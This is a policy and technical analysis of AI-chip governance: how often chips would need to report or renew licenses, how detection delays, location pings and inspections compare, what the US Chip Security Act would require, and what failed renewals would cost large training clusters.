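Half of 10<sup>26</sup> operations may now be enough to train a very capable model. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan credits rapid improvement in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these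 models used "considerably less" than 10<sup>26</sup>, so the example cluster might be able to train one of them from scratch before it locked.

Regulators may also lower the threshold. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that since June 2026 the company has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> operations as the threshold for regulating large developers' models. The example cluster could perform that many in 2.9 days. If it stopped reporting, it would pass the threshold about a day before the monitor reached a judgment.

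Newer chips shorten these times further. Each Nvidia Rubin chip can perform about 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> 16-bit operations per second. With the same number of chips and utilization, a Rubin cluster would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 7.2 days.

| Worst case | Longest time | Operations at 10<sup>15</sup> per second per chip | Operations at 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
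| Monitor detects a violation that the reports reveal | 2 days | 6.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Monitor detects a silent violation | 4 days | 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Silent chips lock | 16 days | 5.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Chips that renewed until refused lock | 18 days | 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, according to Vladimir Nesov in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, on the discussion forum LessWrong. At that speed, a run that used 8-bit numbers throughout would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 40 hours, before the monitor had judged even one honest report. An 8-bit operation may contribute less to training than a 16-bit one, so the two totals aren't fully comparable.

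The post called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov answered that this depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities need. The disclosure covers most of the year's Claude models, but perhaps not the strongest. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0, one of the strongest, may have taken about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that methods found since would reduce that to about 10<sup>26</sup>.

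Nesov's figures are one commenter's guesses, but they make the schedule in the example look loose. Before its chips lock, the older cluster could do about a fifth of the work for the original model, or more than half with the newer methods. The Rubin cluster could finish the newer version with more than a week to spare. More efficient training methods have the same effect as longer grace periods. If a given model needs a third as many operations as before, a cheater could make as much progress on it in 16 days of silence as it previously could in 48.

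A violation could also start from a model that has already been through pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical scores in pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, largely because of later training by trial and error. An owner who lawfully holds a pretrained model could use the whole delay for that later stage. A lock stops the chips but doesn't erase the model, which the owner could save and move to other hardware.

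### Fixed and random reporting times

A chip could report at irregular times, much as inspectors often prefer unannounced visits. Whether that would shorten the detection latency depends on what the owner can see. The table compares three schedules that average one report a day. The times run from the start of a violation to the next report and exclude the time spent on assessment.

| When the chip reports | Average wait if the owner starts just after a report | Longest wait | Average wait if the violation starts at an unrelated moment |
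|---|---|---|---|
| Every 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| At a random time 12 to 36 hours after the last report | 24 hours | 36 hours | 13 hours |
| With the same small chance at every moment | 24 hours | No limit | 24 hours |

An owner who can see each report leave can start cheating just afterwards. The average wait until the next report is then the same under all three schedules, but the fixed schedule has the shortest maximum wait. Under the fully random schedule, about one wait in 20 would be longer than three days.

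The last column covers violations such as an engineer exceeding a limit by mistake. The fixed schedule does best here too, because an irregular schedule has some long gaps and a violation is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one.

Randomness does help if the owner can't tell when an inspection has taken place. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission's research center, models visits to stores of spent nuclear fuel. In the model, an inspector always checks the site at the end of the year and can make one or two surprise visits before then. The operator times the start of the cheating to delay detection as long as possible, and the inspector times the surprise visits to keep that delay short.

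With one surprise visit, the expected detection time is 1.47 quarters if the operator has to fix its plan at the start of the year, and two quarters if it can wait to see when the inspector comes. With two visits, the figures are 0.85 and 1.33 quarters. Announced, evenly spaced visits would also give two quarters with one visit and 1.33 with two. Surprise therefore shortens the expected detection time by about 27% with one visit and 36% with two, but only if the operator can't wait to see when the inspector comes.

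*Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, an older paper, also assumes that the inspected party cannot observe inspections. It works out how to randomize a fixed number of inspections to minimize the worst expected loss from late detection. A chip's reports are hard to hide from its owner because they normally leave through the owner's network. Encryption would conceal a report's contents, but not necessarily the fact that the chip had sent it.

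The choice of schedule also depends on the monitor's aim. Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish between detecting a violation as early as possible and detecting it within a critical time. The average wait matters for the first aim, but the second requires an upper limit on the wait, which a fully random schedule can't provide.

Avenhaus and Krieger preferred the first aim for nuclear sites, partly because other countries take so long to react to a violation that a precise deadline is hard to justify. That reason is weaker for chips that lock by themselves. If a forbidden training run needs at least ten days, a scheme that locks the chips within nine will stop it even if no government has responded.

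### Why pausing fools a snapshot but not a meter

Random timing is more useful when a report describes only what a chip is doing at that moment, because an owner who knows when the report will happen can prepare for it. Suppose a chip reports every day at noon which program it is running. The owner saves the forbidden training run at 11:55, switches to a permitted program, and resumes the run at 12:05. This takes ten minutes a day, or 0.7% of the cluster's time. The reports would never show the violation, so the formula R + A would not apply.

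A location check has the same weakness, though moving a chip takes longer than switching programs. If the monitor checks once a month, an owner could bring the chips back to their declared site for each check and then take them away again. With two days of travel each way, the chips could work at the forbidden site for about 26 days out of 30. With daily checks and six hours of travel each way, they could work there for half the time at most. Hourly checks would keep a chip within half an hour's journey of its declared site. More frequent snapshots therefore help even when the owner knows the schedule, because each one requires another pause or another journey.

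A cumulative meter, such as a lifetime count of operations, doesn't have this weakness. Each chip in the example cluster performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a day. Pausing a chip for ten minutes before its daily report lowers that day's count by 0.7%, but the meter still includes the forbidden work from the other 23 hours and 50 minutes. A chip that reconnects after working offline for three days has to report three days of additional operations. To hide them, the owner would have to corrupt the meter or keep the chip from ever reporting again, and a chip that stops reporting sets off the alarm.

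The meter can't show what the operations were for. Its count is enough to enforce a limit on total operations, but not a ban on a kind of training, because the owner can attribute the operations to something else. A company might say that it used its cluster only to answer customers' questions when half the work was a forbidden training run. The monitor would need other evidence, such as the number of customers or a record of what the chips were running.

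A chip could keep that record itself. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) describes such a method for finding malicious software on small networked devices. A conventional check reports the device's current state only on request, so it misses software that arrives after one check and leaves before the next. Under the *ERASMUS* method, the device examines its own memory on a schedule, authenticates each result with a secret key that other software can't read, and stores it. An outside verifier collects the stored results later.

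A snapshot is measured and reported at the same time, but an accelerator could instead take measurements more often than it reports them. It might record every ten minutes which program it was running and how many other chips it was exchanging data with, then send all 144 records once a day. A violation would then have to fit between two measurements to escape notice, so pausing it once a day would no longer hide it. The detection latency would still be R + A, because the verifier would still have to wait for the daily report.

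The records don't need protected memory, because software on the device could delete them but couldn't forge replacements without the key, and a missing record would be evidence of tampering. But a device that can store n records overwrites the oldest ones if the verifier takes longer than n measuring intervals to collect them. At one record every ten minutes, a chip with room for 1,000 records would start overwriting them after about seven days offline. To cover the three days that can pass before the alarm in the example, it would need room for at least 432.

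The chip can also keep random measurement times secret. Carpent and colleagues suggest using the secret key to generate irregular measurement times within set limits and hiding the timer from the device's other software. The owner would then be in the same position as the nuclear operator who can't see inspections. Suppose a chip takes one snapshot at a hidden, random time each day, and the owner runs forbidden work 10% of the time. The chance that at least one snapshot catches the work is about 52% within a week and 96% within 30 days. Even if it went undetected, the work would take ten times as long as it would running full-time.

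*PowerAlert (2017)*, which describes a tool that looks for tampering by measuring a computer's power use, found the same trade-off in a simulation. An attacker who wanted a low risk of detection had to stay inactive for longer, up to 70% of the time in one case.

It is uncertain how well these methods would carry over to accelerators. Carpent and colleagues tested theirs on small processors. One processor took about seven seconds to examine ten kilobytes of memory, and a faster one took 0.29 seconds to examine ten megabytes, but an accelerator has many gigabytes. A chip could record its program and its connections without examining all its memory, but somebody would have to design that measurement and show that it works. Carpent and colleagues wanted to protect devices from malicious software, whereas a chip's owner can also attack the hardware, including the key and the clock that the records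 depend on.

### Many short silences

The grace period before the alarm also allows repeated disconnections, because it restarts after every report. In the example, a report is due every day and the grace period is two days, so a chip can stay disconnected for almost three days after each report. It can repeat this indefinitely if it reconnects and reports shortly before each alarm. Over 30 days, it would send ten reports instead of 30 and be overdue for about 20 days in total without setting off the alarm.

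A cumulative meter limits what an owner can gain by reporting late. Each late report still includes all the work done since the last one, so the delay mainly stretches the reporting interval from R to R + G<sub>a</sub>. A violation that the monitor should detect within two days might take four days to detect. The owner gains more if the monitor relies on snapshots. A daily location check becomes a check every three days, which gives the owner enough time to use the chips somewhere else between checks.

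Carpent and colleagues faced a similar problem with devices that sometimes have urgent work. They considered letting such a device interrupt a measurement and take it later, within a longer window. But malicious software could then interrupt measurements to avoid detection, or falsely report that the device had been busy. The verifier would need outside information or a policy to decide which interruptions to accept.

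For chips, one such policy would cap total offline time. The monitor adds up how many hours late each chip's reports are and raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, even if no single silence has outlasted the grace period. Suppose the limit is 72 hours in any 30-day period. An owner who disconnects for as long as possible uses 48 of those hours in the first silence, which ends on day 3. The next report is due on day 4, and the chip reaches the limit on day 5. The monitor then takes a day to assess the case, so it detects the pattern by day 6. Without the cap, it would never detect this pattern.

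The cap doesn't require a trusted clock in the chip, because the monitor can use its own clock to record when reports arrive. The 30-day period should be a rolling one. If the count reset on the first of each month, an owner could use 72 hours at the end of one month and another 72 at the start of the next, for a total of six days of silence in close succession.

An owner could still send every report about two hours and 40 minutes late without reaching the limit, but this would lengthen the reporting interval by only 11%. A more serious gap is that an owner with many chips could rotate which ones are overdue. Seventy-two hours is 10% of 30 days, so an owner with 100,000 chips could keep 10,000 overdue at any time while each chip stayed within its limit.

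The monitor could counter rotation with a second limit, on the share of an owner's chips that are overdue at once. A genuine network failure would often exceed that limit too, since a broken cable can disconnect a whole building. But a failure disconnects many chips together and ends when someone repairs it, whereas rotation would produce a steady number of overdue chips, with different ones missing each day, at a site where the network is working.

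## How often would chips have to report under current bills and proposals?

The Chip Security Act, the proposal closest to becoming law, has no fixed reporting interval. This US anti-smuggling bill would require a way to verify that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not gone to a forbidden destination. The Commerce Department would decide which methods are acceptable and how often companies must use them.

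Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-November it was one of three chip bills under consideration for that package. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cited Politico. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures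 needed and expected the defense package within days. The final wording could differ from the versions described here.

### What "periodic" leaves open

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a detailed version for the House defense bill on June 28. It would let the Commerce secretary accept several kinds of "chip security mechanism":

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the buyer has approval to use the chips
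- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US company that keeps secure control of them, one of its subsidiaries, or another body the secretary considers reliable
- location checks through a trusted server
- any other mechanism, or a combination, that the secretary finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The amendment doesn't define "periodic", and the entry on location checks doesn't use the word. A yearly audit and an hourly location check would both qualify. The secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so chips in a country with a smuggling problem might have to report more often than chips elsewhere.

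The time between checks affects how much computing smuggled chips could do before the next one. A smuggler reportedly moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China after installing them to fool inspectors. If those chips left the day after a yearly audit and ran at the same speed and utilization as the H100-class chips in the earlier example, they could perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations before the next audit, three times the threshold that Anthropic has recommended for regulating developers. With quarterly audits the figure would be 7.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and with daily checks about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

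Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticizes the word "periodic" for another reason. Rehman argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. This is a fair criticism of audits, which only show what is at the site on the day. The bill's wording would allow Commerce to require surprise visits, but its weakness is that it leaves them optional.

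### Deadlines and failed checks

The bill is much more specific about the government's deadlines than about when chips would have to report. Under the June amendment, Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on the mechanisms it planned to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations, and one year to issue a final rule and start requiring the mechanisms. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the requirement would have to take effect by the end of December 2027.

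The version introduced in May 2025 allowed only 180 days. Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadline, and worries that a year is too long given the pace of AI development. A year may still be a tight deadline for the companies that have to comply. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, counts a method as near-term if exporters could implement it in about a year.

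Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms, and could then take up to two more years to require them. Chips sold in 2029 might therefore still have only the first generation of checks. The secretary could also decide not to require any stronger mechanisms.

A separate question is what happens when a check fails. The answer has changed as the bill has moved through Congress:

| Version | Interval between checks | Deadline for the first requirement | When a company would have to notify the government |
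|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of July 2025 | "Periodic" for audits and certifications | One year | Promptly, if it obtained credible information that a chip had moved, changed users or suffered tampering |
| House committee, March 2026 | "Periodic" for audits | One year | Whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs |
| Amendment of June 2026 | "Periodic" for audits and attestations | One year | As in the March version, but only if Commerce chose to include this in its rule |

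The July 2025 wording comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up replacement for the original bill. Under that draft, an exporter might not have had to report a chip that stopped responding, since a lack of response alone is hardly credible information that someone has moved the chip. The March version made the lack of confirmation reportable in itself. The June amendment weakened that change by saying the rule "may include" such a requirement, where the March version said it "includes" one.

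The bill would allow a reasonable time for checks and repairs, which is in effect a grace period before an alarm. Commerce would define that period in the final rule. The bill doesn't specify the length of the reporting interval, the grace period, or the assessment time, which would include the company's own review before the government heard anything.

### Reports without locks

Even a strict schedule under this bill would only produce reports. The June amendment keeps a clause from the July 2025 draft saying that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. A license that locks the chip on expiry would presumably fall under the same clause.

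Read literally, the clause means only that Congress is not ordering Commerce to require kill switches; it does not ban them. Another clause preserves the secretary's existing enforcement powers under export control law, but whether those powers would allow the secretary to require a lock is a separate legal question. A company could still comply fully with the act while selling chips without any kind of lock.

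In May 2025, Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, planned a bill that would track chips and prevent them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls. Foster now cosponsors the Chip Security Act, which includes only the tracking. The marked-up draft of July 2025 listed two topics for Commerce's assessment that the June 2026 amendment omits, which are ways to verify a chip's workload and ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips. The first could have led to usage reports and the second to locks. The secretary could still study either under a general provision for other methods.

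If a chip without a lock reported from Shenzhen, or stopped reporting, the government could investigate the exporter, impose penalties and refuse to approve further sales. But the chip would keep working, with no time limit, until somebody seized it or it broke down.

Reports could still stop an ongoing smuggling operation. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal, first reported by Bloomberg, that sent more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months. If the shipments were evenly spaced, about 1,300 chips left each month. Monthly checks could have exposed the first shipment early enough to block most of the others, while a yearly audit might have come after the last one. Hourly checks would add little to daily ones here, because investigators would need days or weeks to act on the results.

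### How a location check works

A location check relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The chip can be no farther away than the signal could have traveled in half that time:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

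Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a reply within one millisecond puts the chip within about 100 kilometers of the server. If a chip meant to be in Kuala Lumpur were in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away, a server in Kuala Lumpur would wait at least 25 milliseconds for its reply. A smuggler could delay the chip's replies, but that would only make it seem farther away. Leaving an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer for the chip wouldn't help, because that computer would have to forward each random number to Shenzhen for the chip to sign.

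This protection depends on the key staying inside the chip. If the smuggler extracted the key, the computer in Kuala Lumpur could sign the replies itself and pass every check, however frequent.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends locating chips by timing messages rather than by satellite positioning. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes timing as much less precise than GPS, but harder to falsify and precise enough for export controls. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal in fiber takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back, so small delays in the network or the chip noticeably affect the result. Timing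 can usually show which country a chip is in, but more frequent checks would not reveal a move across town.

IAPS also found that developers could probably add the checks through software alone, at fairly low cost. That fits the June amendment, under which the act would not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

Chips could report often without generating much traffic. Checking 100,000 chips daily takes little more than one exchange per second, and checking them hourly takes about 28. Following up failed checks is harder. If one check in 1,000 failed because of a network fault or a server under repair, daily checks would produce 100 false alarms a day and hourly checks 2,400. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the law would add work for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at the Bureau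 of Industry and Security, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Those employees would also have to write the regulations, process export license applications and prepare reports to Congress. With so few people, frequent checks would be practical only if companies filtered out most of the false alarms first, or if a chip had to miss several checks in a row before anyone investigated.

### Comparing pings with inspections

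In 2026, CSET published the most detailed comparison of location checks with other methods, written by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise summarized it in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner (2026). The study covers five categories: in-person inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed messages, which the researchers call ping-based location verification.

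Each method was judged on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy. Repeatability matters most for the reporting interval, because a method that confirms a chip's location only once, on delivery, won't detect whether the owner moves it a month later.

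The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two remaining methods, pings and inspections, would detect per dollar. Inspections never detected more than pings. Feldgoise and colleagues therefore consider pings more cost-effective, though seriously limited, and recommend inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

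The result is plausible because costs rise much faster with frequency for inspections than for pings. Most of the cost of pings is in setting up the servers and software, whereas every inspection requires another journey. If a visit cost $10,000, yearly visits to 100 sites would cost $1 million, but monthly visits would cost $12 million a year, as much as the Congressional Budget Office expects the bureau to spend on the whole law through 2031. Companies might pay for the audits, but somebody would still have to send the inspectors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as already extremely constrained.

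A failed ping doesn't show whether a chip has been smuggled or is sitting in a crate awaiting repair. An inspector could check, and could also count the chips in a room and look for signs that somebody has opened them to extract a key. Frequent pings combined with a few inspections would probably work better than either method alone. Inspectors could visit the sites where pings had failed and a random selection of the other sites.

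Feldgoise and colleagues expect location checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but they consider the amount of smuggling this would deter unknowable. They cite an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chips sold before the law took effect might not have to report at all, because the June amendment applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

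### What Nvidia and its industry say about feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

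Foster's account is weak evidence on its own. Foster cosponsors the bill and acknowledges that Nvidia never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. But Nvidia later decided to require overseas neoclouds to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies chips' locations, and that makes it hard to argue that such checks are infeasible in general. Voltgrid News reports that the tool covers 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will begin.

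The association may still be right that a legal mandate would be untested. A cloud provider that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a strong reason to leave the tool running, while a smuggler would want to disable it. Evidence that software can verify a cooperative customer's location does not show that it can resist an uncooperative one. It also does not show how often an honest customer's chips would fail a check by accident, which Commerce would need to know to choose a sensible interval between checks.

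Critics have also objected to surveillance and compared the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that a location check doesn't decrypt anything. It says location data would go to companies, not in real time to the government, and that companies would notify the authorities only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That fits the main reporting duty in the July 2025 draft better than the one in the March 2026 version, which would also cover failures to confirm a location. The June amendment would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. How well the bill protects privacy would therefore depend on the regulations, and more frequent checks would give companies, and perhaps the government,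 a more detailed history of each chip's location.

The amendment also lets the secretary waive any of its requirements if they would unduly burden American competitiveness and certain other conditions are met. Commerce would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification. A country whose customers objected to tracking might therefore hope for a waiver instead of a longer reporting interval.

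### What an international agreement would need

Countries that agreed to limit AI development would want to know what chips were doing as well as where they were. The Chip Security Act would provide a limited basis for checking this. Rehman suggests that Commerce's records of exported chips could later help to verify a treaty, and would make those records compulsory for that reason. But the June amendment exempts chips inside the United States, so a rival country could not use the records to learn how much computing power American companies had at home.

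Proposals for such agreements therefore add operating licenses. Examples are Scher and Thiergart's proposal and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025). How soon a pause would take effect depends on the size of the licenses.

The table shows the delay for a cluster of 100,000 H100-class chips, again at 40% utilization, if the chips hold no stored licenses and lock as soon as their current one runs out.

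| Running time per license | Longest wait after the decision to pause | Operations the cluster could still perform |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | One hour | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| One day | One day | 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| One week | One week | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 30 days | 30 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

With 30-day licenses, a cluster could perform more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations after the order to pause. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used fewer than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. Such a delay might be acceptable if the agreement only had to ensure that chips eventually stopped working in a country that had withdrawn from it, but it would be far too long in an emergency. One-day licenses would reduce the number of operations possible after the order by a factor of 30, but each chip would then depend on a daily message from the issuer, and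 each government would have to trust the issuer to keep sending those messages.

The licensing literature gives negotiators little basis for choosing between these periods, because Petrie's are only assumptions and O'Gara and colleagues leave the question open. An agreement could also use more than one period, for example daily usage reports to reveal a violation early and weekly licenses to limit how long it could continue.

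## What would missed reports and renewals cost a working data center?

Shorter licenses would let an issuer stop a cluster sooner, but they would also require more renewals, and any renewal can fail even if the chip's owner has done nothing wrong. A missed report would usually lead to a phone call or an inspection at most, whereas a missed renewal could stop thousands of chips even if it locked only one of them.

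In a large training run, each chip processes its share of the data or the model, and then the chips combine their results and update the model before any of them begins the next step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes runs at Meta in which a step takes about 20 seconds. If one chip locks partway through a step, the others can't finish it. They can't continue without the locked chip either, because the usual communication software fixes the list of chips when the job starts. The operator has to stop the job, find a replacement, reconnect all the chips and reload the model.

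With 98,000 chips, this took up to ten minutes, even after Meta's engineers had worked to shorten it. Reconnecting the chips alone took about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 chips. A larger cluster therefore takes longer to recover from each lock, and it also has more chips that could lock.

### What checkpoints save

A stopped run can resume from its last checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training that the operator saves regularly, so the cluster repeats only the work done since then. Meta's system saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about 33 minutes, so a full restart at a random moment would repeat about 17 minutes of work on average. With another ten minutes for the restart itself, one locked chip would delay the whole cluster by about 27 minutes.

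Smaller clusters can lose more time per stoppage. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a late-2025 training run on 480 Nvidia B200 chips. The run stopped abnormally once every 56 hours on average. For most of the run, the operators saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours. Each stop erased an average of 0.98 hours of work, and reloading the model and data took another 33 minutes.

Saving a checkpoint took only about 18 seconds, so the operators could have done it more often. A standard formula balances the time spent saving against the work lost in a failure:

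best interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures) = √(2 × 18 seconds × 56.2 hours) ≈ 45 minutes

A license runs out at a predictable time, whereas the formula assumes that failures come without warning. A chip that had failed to renew could alert the training software before its allowance ran out. The software could then save a checkpoint and switch to a spare before the first chip locked, so the cluster would lose only the time needed to restart.

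### Renewals that fail by chance

Suppose that one renewal in a million fails, that the chip makes only one attempt, and that it locks if the attempt fails. For 100,000 chips that renew daily:

100,000 chips × 90 renewals × 1/1,000,000 = 9 stoppages in 90 days

With hourly renewals, the number of stoppages rises to 216, or one every ten hours. At 27 minutes each, nine stoppages would take up four hours, or about 0.2% of the cluster's time, while 216 would take up 96 hours, or 4.4%.

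An operator can avoid nearly all of these stoppages by renewing early and retrying after a failure. Suppose a chip with a daily license requests a new one when it has six hours left, and retries every hour if necessary. That gives it six attempts before it locks. If each attempt had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all six failing would be one in a trillion. The cluster could then expect one such stoppage in about 27,000 years, even though each attempt is 10,000 times more likely to fail than in the previous example.

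Early renewal has a small drawback for the issuer. If the new license adds to the old one, a chip that renews with six hours left briefly holds 30 hours of permission instead of 24, which lengthens the stopping time. If the new license replaces the old one, the chip never holds more than 24 hours, but it has to renew every 18 hours.

Hourly licenses could use the same method. A chip that requested its next license 30 minutes before the current one expired and tried again every five minutes would also get six attempts. But a single network fault could easily last all 30 minutes, so the attempts would not really be independent.

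### How often large runs stop already

Operators of large clusters are used to interruptions, because with so many parts, failures are frequent even when each part rarely fails. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that even if each link between a chip and a network switch lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would probably have its first link failure within half an hour.

The best-known figures on interruptions come from Meta's training of Llama 3, published in 2024. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. It still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). Newer figures cover a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips, which averages 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers and spends 95% to 97% of its time training. The table assumes eight chips per server for that job and also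 shows how often a 100,000-chip cluster would stop if each chip caused interruptions at the same rate.

| Training run | Chips | Average time between interruptions | Equivalent for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (published 2024) | Up to 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Lablup's cluster (2025) | 480 | 56 hours | 16 minutes |
| Meta's recurring job (published 2026) | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes |

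These counts aren't strictly comparable. Lablup's, for instance, includes some runs that operators ended themselves. Scaling failure rates in proportion to the number of chips can also mislead. Salpekar and colleagues put the rate with 100,000 chips at one failure every 18 minutes, almost three times the rate you'd get by scaling up from Meta's smaller job.

At one failure every 18 minutes, the cluster would have 7,200 interruptions in 90 days. Nine failed renewals would add about 0.1% to that number, and 216 would add 3%. Occasional failed renewals would therefore disrupt the cluster much less than faulty memory and cables, even without retries.

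A cluster that failed this often would also have to save its work more frequently. If a checkpoint took 18 seconds there too, the formula would give an interval of about three minutes between checkpoints. The cluster would then lose about 12 minutes each time a chip locked, instead of 27.

Even so, a job that restarted completely every 18 minutes would spend ten of those minutes recovering, leaving only 44% of its time for training. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divide the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group stops, and it later copies the current state of the model from a healthy group. In a test with 98,000 chips, this reduced the delay from ten minutes to three and raised the share of useful time to 80%. *PHOENIX* (2026) describes another method, which recovered a job on 64 servers in about 30 seconds. Restarting that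 job from a checkpoint took 150 seconds, plus the time to repeat lost work.

Both methods should work for a locked chip as well as a broken one. With three-minute delays, the 216 stoppages from hourly renewals would halt work for about 11 hours in 90 days, rather than 96 hours. But neither helps if most of the chips lock at once.

### Failures that every chip shares

Retries don't help when every attempt fails for the same reason. The issuer's servers might be down, a digger might have cut the site's cable, or a faulty update might make the chips reject valid licenses. These shared failures matter much more than random ones, and the operator's main protection against them is the time left on the licenses.

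A job that needs all its chips to run in step stops when the first license expires. Suppose 100,000 chips have daily licenses that expire at evenly spaced times, and each chip renews at the last moment. If the issuer's servers fail at noon, the average chip still has 12 hours left, but the first one locks within about a second. If every chip always renews with at least six hours left, the job can continue until six in the evening. Staggering renewals spreads the issuer's work over the day, but it makes early renewal essential.

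A cut cable would affect some kinds of work more than others. In Lablup's cluster, the servers loaded their training data in about 25 minutes and then read almost nothing from the site's own storage, although they still had to save checkpoints. A training run like that could continue for days without an outside connection, so the license would impose a deadline that the work doesn't otherwise have. A cluster that answers customers' questions can't reach them once the cable breaks, so a lock would add downtime only if the chips stayed locked after the cable was repaired.

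Missed renewals caused by faulty updates may be the hardest to prevent. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) found in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, from the data center research organization Uptime Institute, that mistakes in configuration and change management were the most common causes of major network outages. A chip that received a bad licensing update would keep failing to renew, however often it tried. An operator could limit the damage by updating a small group of chips first, but only if those chips were due to renew soon enough to reveal the fault before the rest were updated.

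### How long outages last

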